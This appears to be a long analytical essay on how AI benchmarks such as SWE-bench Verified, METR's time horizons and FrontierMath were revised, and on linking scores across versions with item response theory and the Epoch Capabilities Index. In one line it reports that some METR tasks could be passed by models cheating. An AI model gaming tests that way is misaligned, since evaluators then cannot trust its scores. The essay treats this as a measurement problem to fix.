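For each task in SWE-bench Verified, the model receives the code of a Python project and a description of a problem a user reported. The model edits the code, and the benchmark then runs tests the model hasn't seen. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after software developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500.

Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified in its own harness. Its *SWE-bench Verified* records a major upgrade on 12 February 2026 that changed the tools, the environments in which the code runs, and the limits on tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The new limits are so high that only models with unusual problems, such as being stuck in a loop, reach them. When Epoch reran key models after the upgrade, they performed significantly better.

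Epoch leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its computers, for example because they need internet access, and uses the other 484. These exclusions explain very little of the improvement. On a public leaderboard, they would have changed GPT-5 Mini's score from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference could be at most 3.2 points, if a model solved all of the other tasks and none of the 16. Other testers made their own exclusions under the same benchmark name. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

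Even after the upgrade, Epoch's setup gave lower scores than the companies reported. gu-log's blog post *Epoch AI Re-Ran SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 scored 68% in Epoch's test, while OpenAI reported 76.3%. The post attributes the whole gap to the harness. That may be right, but two testers can also differ in their effort settings, the tasks they include and the number of attempts.

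Epoch ran some of the same models before and after the upgrade, which gave it the data needed to convert scores between versions. But it didn't list how each model's score changed or publish a conversion, and its default chart shows only results from the new version.

Eleven days after Epoch's upgrade, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It chose 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers review each one. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

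Some tests were too narrow and rejected correct work. In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. Other tests were too wide. One description covers a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also check whether two other faults are fixed.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because they were hard for o3. That is about 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the benchmark's 500, and there may be more among the tasks OpenAI didn't check. Epoch had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%.

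Flawed tests increase the effect of contamination on scores. A capable model can solve a sound task without having seen the solution. But if the tests check for something that the task description leaves out, a model that has memorized the original fix has a large advantage, and an equally skilled model that hasn't will usually fail.

This makes the later scores hard to interpret. A model that scores 97% fails only 15 of the 500 tasks. If Vals AI used all 500 with the original tests, its top model must have passed at least 67 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI had described as extremely difficult or impossible. The benchmark's developers have repaired some tasks over time, and stronger models may be better at guessing what a test requires. But memorization is another obvious possible explanation, and we can't distinguish between these explanations from the score alone.

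Vals AI has since archived the benchmark and kept the old results online. OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, which it thought was less contaminated. It later re-examined that benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon may itself take more or less than two hours on such a task.

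METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes the data behind the estimate. Each task has a length, which METR either measured by timing people or estimated. A model typically attempts each task eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure. METR then fits a curve of the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $h$, the probability is one half. The horizon therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite and how long METR thinks they take people.

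On 29 January 2026, METR replaced version 1.0 of its time horizon measure with version 1.1. According to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. This raised the total from 170 to 228, but only about 102 tasks were the same in both versions. Many of the changes fixed confusing descriptions, scoring errors or tasks that models could pass by cheating. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31. METR also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK government's AI Security Institute.

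METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models. Some of the others were no longer publicly available, some would have needed a heavily modified harness, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. The table shows seven of the new estimates, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
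| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The horizons of the oldest models in the table went down and those of the newer ones went up, so progress looks faster. If every horizon had changed by the same percentage, the growth rate would have stayed the same. For models since 2023, the time in which the best horizon doubles fell from 165 days to 131, which raises growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year.

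Over the whole period since 2019, the doubling time stayed at 196 days. METR had not retested the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both calculations, so this agreement is only limited evidence that the two sets of scores are comparable.

METR points out that the new estimates generally lie within the old confidence intervals. But those intervals allow for drawing an entirely different set of tasks, and the two suites share many. The estimates should therefore agree more closely than the intervals imply, so the changes could be real even when the intervals overlap.

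METR also tested the two changes separately. It ran three models on both sets of tasks in both systems and measured the following horizons, in minutes.

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

For o3, the new tasks added 22 minutes in Vivaria and 41 in Inspect. Some of that difference is chance, but on the old tasks GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria. METR needed these extra runs to separate the causes, and it concludes that most of the changes came from the new tasks and random variation between runs, with a relatively small share from the software.

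The harder problem is that the new tasks may have changed what the score measures. METR thinks they probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and accepts "this slight change in the quantity being estimated" because the suite is better overall. In the terms used for the second, METR changed the definition a little as well as the realization.

METR did not publish a formula for converting old horizons into new ones. Costa later fitted a formula using data from seven models and found that version 1.1 increases the ratios between horizons. If one model's horizon was twice another's in version 1.0, it would be about 2.3 times the other's in version 1.1, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 2.6. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still includes both series, along with the raw data and the analysis code.

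The revision matters to forecasters, who rely on these trends. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treats tenfold annual growth as a sign that AI may match people at nearly all mental work within a few years. METR's doubling times since 2024 imply tenfold annual growth in version 1.0 and seventeenfold in version 1.1. Much of that difference comes from the choice of tasks.

Within weeks of the expanded suite's release, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described it as nearly saturated.

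### FrontierMath

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath in November 2024 with 300 original problems in three tiers, because the best models were solving nearly everything in older mathematics tests. The leading models solved less than 2% of the new problems. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, with 50 research-level problems. Most of these problems came from professors and postdoctoral researchers who condensed weeks of work into one question with an answer a computer could check, according to henry (2026) in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article for the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The top score on Tier 4 at launch was about 5%.

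Conditions changed even within the first version. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token limit tenfold because more and more models were running out, but it reran only a selection of recent, strong models. After that, scores under the same heading came from two different token limits.

The bigger problem was errors in the questions. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the original estimate that 7% of problems contained errors. Then OpenAI noticed more mistakes than it expected while testing its models, according to henry. Epoch had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 look for suspicious problems, and mathematicians checked what they found. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It released the corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath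 Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists the changes.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 |
| Corrected | 123 | 12 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 |

Altogether, Epoch corrected or removed 147 of 350 problems. That is 42%, six times the original estimate.

Errors on this scale had affected conclusions about the models. Epoch's earlier article estimated that the models of the time could solve at most 70% of FrontierMath, even with many attempts. It attributed the remaining 30% mostly to the models' limits, but some of it must have come from faulty problems, on which a correct answer could be marked wrong.

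*The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that when Epoch AI ran models on the new version, the rankings were similar but scores were "higher across the board". Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. Epoch published no formula for converting old scores and kept them on a separate page marked as the old version.

The missing formula matters because the shift could be very large. Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology site, reports that GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52% on Tiers 1–3 and 40% on Tier 4 of version 1. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 75% on Tier 4 of version 2. These may be different models, since only the first report specifies the Pro version, but it is unclear whether the corrections alone could explain such a jump.

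Epoch keeps two Tier 4 problems public and scores models on the rest, which leaves 48 in version 1 and 41 in version 2. A score of 40% on version 1 means 19 solved problems. Suppose all 19 were sound, and the 12 corrected problems and the 7 removed ones were all in the scored set. Then the model solved 19 of the 29 sound problems, or 66%. If it did equally well on the corrected ones, it would score 66% on version 2. To reach 75%, or 31 of 41, it would have to solve all 12 corrected problems. So the corrections could explain most of the jump, and just possibly all of it.

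The same method fails for Tiers 1–3, where it turns 52% into about 93%, above Fable 5's leading score of 87%. The method assumes that the model earned no credit on faulty problems and would do as well on the corrected ones as on the rest. At least one of these assumptions is probably wrong for Tiers 1–3, so counting the errors is a poor substitute for running the same models on both versions.

Some reports didn't make the benchmark version clear. The Decoder, for example, compared Fable 5's 88% with a score below 10% for an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, without saying which version the older score came from. It's still safe to conclude that Fable 5 did much better, because the corrections can't turn 10% into anything near 88%. With scores in the middle of the range, such a comparison could be badly misleading.

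In September 2026, about three months after Tier 4 was corrected, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on it, or 40 of the 41 problems, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The model also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated, fourteen months after launching it with the suggestion that some problems might resist AI for decades. The top score rose from about 5% on version 1 to 97.6% on version 2. By the method above, 5% on version 1 corresponds to about 8% on version 2, so the change of version accounts for only about 3 points of the rise.

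Saturation also weakened the check for contamination, which compares the share of problems a model solves among those OpenAI could see and those it couldn't. GPT-5.4 Pro solved different shares of the two groups, but a model that misses one problem in 41 does almost perfectly on both.

Epoch has since moved on to harder problems. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham, 2026) introduces 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved as of August 2026, which AI systems must prove or disprove within a fixed budget. According to henry, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%, compared with its score of 97.6% on Tier 4.

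## Can one capability scale survive the replacement of its tests?

The hardest tier of FrontierMath lasted fourteen months before a model solved nearly all of it. Tracking AI progress over several years requires joining many such short series of scores from different tests. Examination boards have long done something similar for students because they can't use the same questions every year.

### How examiners link two tests

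To relate an old test to a new one, an examiner needs either students who take both or questions that appear in both. Suppose this year's students do worse overall than last year's, but equally well on the twenty questions that the tests share. Then the two groups are probably equally able, and the new test is harder.

Linking two tests by giving both to the same students is awkward, because the students get tired and learn from the first test. A fixed AI model does neither, so anchor models can link tests better than students can, as long as companies keep the models available. Repeating questions across tests works less well for AI models than for students, because the models may have seen the old questions in training.

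Psychometricians, who study how tests measure people, reserve the word "equating" for links that make scores interchangeable. Both tests must measure the same ability with equal reliability, and one conversion rule must hold for every group of test-takers. The rule must also be symmetrical, so that converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score. Ordinary statistical prediction is not symmetrical. If two tests have a correlation of 0.8, a student who scores 2 standard deviations above average on one is predicted to score 1.6 above average on the other. Predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28 instead of the original 2.

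Links between AI benchmarks rarely meet these conditions. A programming test and a mathematics test measure different things, and a test with 41 problems is usually less reliable than one with 500. A looser link can still show roughly how models compare, but a converted score only estimates what a model would have scored on the other test.

PISA, the OECD's survey of 15-year-olds, shows how much error can remain even when tests are linked carefully. Each round is linked to earlier ones by repeating some of their confidential questions. To estimate the linking error, the OECD rescores the older round using question difficulties calculated from newer data and checks how much the countries' averages change. For reading between 2015 and 2018, the error was 3.93 points on a scale with a standard deviation of about 100.

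Suppose that a country's reading average fell by 8 points, and that each of its two averages had a sampling error of 2.5 points. Sampling alone makes the change uncertain by 3.5 points, so the fall looks real. With the linking error, the uncertainty is

$$\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2 + 3.93^2} = 5.3 \ \text{points},$$

and the fall could easily be chance. Testing more students would not help, because the linking error comes from the questions.

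### Comparing models that never took the same test

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted item response theory, a method that psychometricians use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. They applied it to AI models and whole benchmarks, with the equation

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

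$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, and $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, both measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the expected score is 50%. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, rising steeply in the middle and flattening at both ends. The slope $\alpha_b$ determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. A benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard has a high slope, because a small increase in capability takes a model from solving few of them to solving most.

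The following invented example has three models and two tests. Models A and C never take the same test.

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | not tested | 50% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| C | not tested | 50% | 50% |

The averages are equal, but C is the best model, since it beat B on Test 2 and B beat A on Test 1. The averages are misleading because the models took tests of different difficulty. In simulations, *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) also found that simple averaging can fail badly when many scores are missing and difficulty varies. The paper leaves confirmation on real data to future work.

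Suppose that both slopes are 1 and that Test 1 has a difficulty of 0. Model A scored 50% on Test 1, so its capability is also 0. Model B scored 80%, or four successes for every failure, so the equation gives it a capability of ln 4, or 1.39. B scored 20% on Test 2, so that test's difficulty is 1.39 above B's capability, or 2.77. Model C scored 50% on Test 2, so its capability is also 2.77. The equation then predicts that C would score 94% on Test 1 and that A would score 6% on Test 2.

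These predictions depend on the assumption that the slopes are equal. With other slopes for Test 2, the same four scores give different results.

| Slope of Test 2 | Capability of C | C's predicted score on Test 1 | Predicted Test 2 score of a model with 90% on Test 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.16 | 98% | 27% |
| 1 | 2.77 | 94% | 36% |
| 2 | 2.08 | 89% | 56% |

We can determine the slope of Test 2 if another model besides B takes both tests, as the last column shows. If that model gets 90% on Test 1 and 56% on Test 2, the slope is about 2. With only B in common, we can't determine the slope, so we know that C is better than A but have little idea how much better.

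### Choosing a zero and a unit

Even with complete data, the equation doesn't determine the scale's origin or unit. If we add 100 to every capability and every difficulty, the differences stay the same and so do the predicted scores. The predictions also stay the same if we double all the capabilities and difficulties and halve the slopes. Somebody has to choose the origin and unit, which Newcomb's two numbers fixed for ephemeris time.

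Ho and colleagues chose WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, and gave it a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. Gaps between scores can be compared with each other. The best models improved by about 0.55 a year, so the gap of 1.05 between these two models is almost two years of progress at that rate. The ratio of their scores is meaningless because it depends on where zero was set.

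### What the scores could support

The paper uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which fill about a fifth of the full table. Ho and colleagues left out models with three or fewer scores, then looked for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones.

For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the equation explained 81% of the variation on average. That is encouraging, but the fit had already used those scores. A better test was to predict METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues fitted a line on about 60% of the models that METR had measured and checked it on the others, where capability explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Individual benchmarks with enough data typically explained 62%. The resulting formula is

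$$\text{time horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C_m - 4.58},$$

which gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 181 minutes, between METR's old and new estimates.

The method is weakest at the edges of the data. Two models that score 1% and 2% on a hard test can be as far apart in capability as two that score 50% and 67%. But on a test with 48 problems, the difference between 1% and 2% is less than one problem. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason, since hardly any model had done well on them yet.

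The scale also keeps the faults of the tests. Many outside scores came from different harnesses, and errors in the questions limit how high a model can score, but the equation has no term for either problem.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It sets the origin and unit by fixing two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, much as the Celsius scale once used melting ice and boiling water. For any other model,

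$$\text{ECI}_m = 130 + 20 \times \frac{C_m - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}{C_{\text{GPT-5}} - C_{\text{Sonnet}}}.$$

The Rosetta Stone paper put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 1.81, OpenAI's o3 at 2.51 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Those values would give o3 an index of 146.7. In September 2026, Epoch AI put o3 at 147.1, using many more tests and a new way of fitting the equation.

The current fit covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. In its *Methodology*, Epoch explains that the fit now produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best one, and reports the average and a 90% interval. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, where the tests are most informative.

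Because benchmarks differ in slope, the same rise in percentage score can represent very different amounts of progress. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty on the index, 145.4, but a model needs to gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI.

Epoch AI advises people to interpret only the differences between models' scores on its index, because a single score has no meaning by itself. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon. METR's horizons are now among the 59 benchmarks in the index, so they no longer provide an independent check.

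### What a refit does to old scores

Epoch AI estimates all the model capabilities, test difficulties and slopes together, so a new test can change an old model's score even if nobody has run that model again. Epoch warns that such values "may shift slightly". The table compares Epoch's September 2026 results with an earlier set whose newest model dates from September 2025.

| Model | Earlier table | September 2026 | 90% interval in 2026 |
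|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 99.9 | 93.9 | 81.4–102.4 |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 113.6 | 106.0–117.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 126.7 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 138.0 | 139.7 | 137.3–140.8 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 134.9 | 140.6 | 137.4–142.4 |
| Grok 4 | 145.9 | 146.9 | 145.3–148.5 |

Most scores changed little. Among the roughly 90 models with a single entry in both tables, the median change was about 0.7 points, and about one in eight moved by more than 2 points. Kimi K2 is the worst case in the table. It went from 3 points behind DeepSeek-R1 to 1 point ahead, and its old score lies outside its new interval.

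The scores of nearly all the models between the two anchors rose, usually by about a point. This narrowed GPT-5's lead over them, because its own score is fixed at 150 by definition, just as the mass of the prototype kilogram was fixed at one kilogram.

New tests are only one possible cause of these shifts. Epoch also changed how it fits the equation. It used to list each setting of a model separately, but now it combines them by taking the model's best score on each benchmark. Taking the best score favours models tested in many settings, since each extra run is another chance of a high score.

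Combining the settings also changed the upper anchor. In the earlier table, GPT-5 scored 150 at medium effort and 149.6 at high effort. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* assigns 150 to GPT-5 at high effort. The scale now assigns it to GPT-5's best results from any setting. Moving the anchor from medium to high effort would stretch the earlier scale by 1.9%. The change is small, but it shows that "GPT-5 = 150" is not a complete definition.

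In a discussion of *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*, a reader asked how Epoch would re-base the index over time. Epoch's rough plan was to keep the two anchors, though it has also said it may revisit them.

### Errors far from the anchors

In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch reported a record index of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. That is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or 2.2 times the distance between the anchors. Most of the increase lies beyond the upper anchor, so the score is an extrapolation.

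Suppose that the fit places GPT-5 slightly too close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so that the real distance between them is 5% larger, and that it places every other model correctly. The new model's index should then be

$$130 + \frac{44}{1.05} = 171.9.$$

If the real distance is 5% smaller, the index should be 176.3. A 5% error moves the score by about 2.2 points in either direction. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the misplaced anchor, the shift is only about 1.2 points, because the new model is 24 points from GPT-5. At 5 points per doubling, a 2.2-point shift would change METR's time horizon by about a third.

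Such an error matters much less when people compare two recent models. The previous record, set by GPT-6 Astra, was 169, which is 5 points below the current one. A 5% error in the unit would change that gap by only a quarter of a point.

Epoch's intervals already allow for some of this. Epoch fixes the anchors at 130 and 150 in every set of plausible values, so the anchors have no intervals, and the uncertainty in the distance between them is included in the other models' intervals. In September 2026 the interval for GPT-5.1, which is close to the upper anchor, was about 2 points wide. The interval for Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, was more than 6 points wide, and that for LLaMA-7B, at 96, was almost 18. But these intervals assume that the equation is right and the scores are valid measurements, so they don't include the effects of contamination or a changed harness.

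### How errors grow along a chain

Today's best models and those of 2023 have few useful tests in common, because the old tests are too easy for the new models and the new tests were too hard for the old ones. Models and tests from the years between have to connect them. If each link in such a chain has an independent error $s$, the errors partly cancel, and the total after $n$ links is

$$s_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{s^2 + s^2 + \dots + s^2} = s\sqrt{n}.$$

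If all the links err in the same direction, the total error is $ns$. The table shows both cases for an error of 2 points per link.

| Links | Independent errors | Errors in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 9 | 6 | 18 |

According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, they would gain 126 points over nine years, with one link a year. Independent errors would add up to 6 points, which would hardly matter. If the errors were all in the same direction, they would account for 18 points, or a seventh of the apparent progress, and a longer series would not reduce that share.

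Contamination could produce such errors, because it nearly always raises scores. Adding more anchor models to each link reduces independent errors, but it does not help if all the models have seen the same test questions.

A joint fit like Epoch's is usually stronger than a single chain, because models and benchmarks connect in many ways. But when a model has taken both the old and the corrected version of FrontierMath, Epoch includes only the new score in the fit. This avoids counting nearly the same questions twice, but it leaves no model linking the two versions directly, and such models are the best evidence of how the versions compare.

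For models with only an old score, Epoch corrects for the faulty problems by treating the maximum score as 57% on Tiers 1–3 and 60% on Tier 4. This assumes that models earned no credit on the faulty problems, but GPT-5.5 Pro's old score had already made that doubtful for Tiers 1–3.

*Epoch AI*, a page of online notes, describes Anthropic's internal version of the index as an adaptation of Epoch's software that covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. According to the notes, the internal scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because the two sets of data are only sparsely connected. As in the example of models A, B and C, a few shared results may establish which model is ahead but not by how much. Using the same two anchors in both versions would not solve this, since a different mix of tests could still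 place a new model at a different distance from them.

### One ability or several?

The equation gives each model a single capability, as if a model that is better at programming were also better at everything else. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true and chose a single capability for simplicity.

Epoch AI found that benchmarks tend to rank models similarly even when they test different fields, which supports using a single number. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

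Strong correlations between benchmark scores only partly support the claim that the benchmarks measure the same ability, because newer models tend to be better at everything. Height and vocabulary are also strongly correlated among children of different ages, because both increase as children grow up. A fairer test would compare models of similar age and overall strength.

The remaining differences follow a pattern. Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, which involves interpreting images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. An earlier analysis by Greg Burnham, which Ho and colleagues cite, found that the main pattern after general capability was strength in coding combined with weakness in vision and mathematics, which Burnham called "Claudiness". These differences break the rule that a conversion should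 work for every group, because a link between a coding test and a vision test would depend on whether the anchor models came from Anthropic or Google.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives a partial answer, with separate scores for areas such as mathematics and software engineering. A mathematics score of 160 means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160. These scores help readers who care about a particular skill, but they are noisier because each area has fewer tests to link.

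The choice of tests matters most when companies change what they work on. If they all focused on coding for a year, an index with many coding tests would rise quickly and one with few would rise slowly, even though both used the same equation and accurately measured performance on their own tests.

### Which tests, and who reports them

An index that treats each benchmark equally can also give too much weight to one kind of test. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would make its questions count about twice as much. AI companies and researchers often publish closely related tests, so such double counting happens unintentionally.

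In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tried to keep redundant benchmarks from distorting the ranking. They fitted a curve for each benchmark, much as Epoch does, but gave less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions were similar. They used 5,371 developer-reported scores for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks. To test the weights, they added four exact copies of one benchmark at a time. The copies moved each model by an average of 1.95 places in the ranking with equal weights and 0.63 with the new weights.

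The advantage disappeared when only a quarter of the relevant models had scores on the copies. The weights then moved models 0.76 places, slightly more than the 0.68 under equal weighting, because when a model had a score on only one of five near-identical tests, that score got too little weight. Lin and Lin reduced the movement to 0.15 places by calculating each model's weights from only the tests it had taken.

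Neither version clearly improved predictions of how models would rank on Lin and Lin's held-out tests. Adding benchmarks improved the predictions with or without the special weights. The weights therefore seem useful mainly as protection against duplicates, and they do not show that Epoch's rankings are wrong. The proposed weighted definition of the second raises a similar question about who sets the weights, but its clocks all measure the same quantity.

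Selective reporting is harder to correct. A company can publish only the tests on which its model did well. Epoch responds that it runs many tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which include bad results as well as good ones. Epoch also notes some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, tune them to benchmarks more aggressively. If so, the index might overstate how close those models are to the leaders.

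Epoch's approach works better for recent models than for old ones. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from 4,605 scores, mostly collected by Epoch, and counted where they came from. Developers supplied 40% of the scores on the ten benchmarks that connected older models with newer ones, compared with 19% on the other benchmarks. The long-term comparison therefore relies more on developers' scores, which are the hardest for outsiders to check.

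### Few models and thousands of questions

Psychometricians developed item response theory for exams with many students and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks often have thousands of questions and perhaps a hundred models. Standard methods also often assume that abilities follow a bell curve, but the models form clusters, since a company may release five versions of one system.

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated this situation under 18,000 conditions, with data modelled on six widely used benchmarks, and compared four ways of estimating capabilities and question difficulties. The older statistical methods could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The faster methods could rank models unreliably when there were few models or when their capabilities did not follow a bell curve.

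This criticism applies mainly to methods that work with individual questions. Epoch works with 59 benchmark scores instead of many thousands of answers, so it can use a slower, more careful method. It also doesn't assume that capabilities follow a bell curve. The general warning about small numbers still applies to new benchmarks on which only a few models have been tested.

A whole-benchmark average doesn't show which questions a model got right. Ho and colleagues would prefer question-level results but could not get them for many benchmarks. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that maintainers should publish them, partly so that researchers can check whether a benchmark measures one ability or mixes in something else, such as skill with its answer format. Zhu's results suggest that this check matters. On five benchmarks with usable question-level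 data, the capability estimated from the questions had a median rank correlation of 0.73 with the general scale. For chess puzzles it was 0.10, so a model's place on the general scale was almost no guide to its skill at them.

### The same ranking with different spacing

Zhu wanted to know how fast AI is getting cheaper for a given level of capability. Measuring this is a demanding test of a capability scale, because the scale must give the distances between models as well as their order.

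Before using the scale, Zhu checked the ten connecting benchmarks for signs of drift. If a benchmark hasn't drifted, models with equal capability should get about equal scores on it, whatever year they came out. Nine had enough data for this check, and six of those failed. Contamination is a plausible cause, though models from different years differ in other ways too.

Zhu then rebuilt the scale without those six benchmarks. The two scales' rankings had a correlation of 0.998, which would normally count as excellent agreement, but their price results for January 2025 to July 2026 agreed much less well.

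| Treatment of uncertainty in capability | Annual price fall, all ten benchmarks | Annual price fall, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 59% | 32% |
| Correct for it statistically | 53% | 30% |
| Use a range of plausible capabilities | 40% | 29% |

The change was small enough to be chance in the last row, which shows the method Zhu had chosen in advance, but not in the other two. The six benchmarks barely affected the ranking of the models, but they did affect how far apart the models were, and therefore the estimated price of extra capability.

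This weakens a common defence of capability scales. Zhu's scale and Epoch's index rank 504 models in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.93, and the index also matches most people's impression of which models are better well. Such agreement is good evidence for the ranking but poor evidence for claims that depend on the spacing between scores, such as "progress has doubled in speed".

Epoch makes a claim of this sort when it compares gains of 14 points a year since the first reasoning models with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length before answering. A wrong unit can't explain the difference, because it would change both rates by the same percentage. Uneven spacing could explain it, for example if contamination inflated the scores of recent models more than those of older ones.

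Ho and colleagues checked their method for false positives using simulated data in which progress never sped up. The method still detected an acceleration in 38% of cases on average, even though the simulated scores contained no contamination. On the real data, it found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. METR's time horizons suggest a speed-up of similar size in the same year, which makes the finding more believable. But METR also tests many of the same models, often on programming, so the two results are not fully independent.

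## Which parts of the second's history carry over to AI benchmarks, and which do not?

Metrologists replaced the basis of the second twice and kept old measurements usable. They kept the unit's definition separate from the clocks that produced it, ran the old and new references side by side, chose the new value to match the old one, and went on using the old reference where it still helped. Benchmark maintainers can copy these steps, but the steps worked partly because of facts about time, atoms and international committees that may have no equivalent in AI testing.

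### What maintainers can copy

METR's time horizon illustrates the difference between a definition and a realization. The definition is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The realization is the 228 tasks, the estimates of how long people need for them, and the testing software. Correcting a faulty scoring script would improve the realization, but replacing the programming tasks with legal work would change what the horizon measures, even if the name and formula stayed the same.

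Many benchmarks have only a realization. A score on 41 problems covers only those problems, just as a kilogram was once the mass of one cylinder. *The Scandal of Ephemeris Time* describes a similar choice in the debates over the second. One side wanted a stable definition based on celestial mechanics, though it was hard to realize, and the other wanted a precise technical standard that people would have to revise as technology improved. "Skill at research mathematics" could keep its meaning for decades, but nobody can measure it directly. The corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath is easy to measure, but a model solved nearly all of it within about three months.

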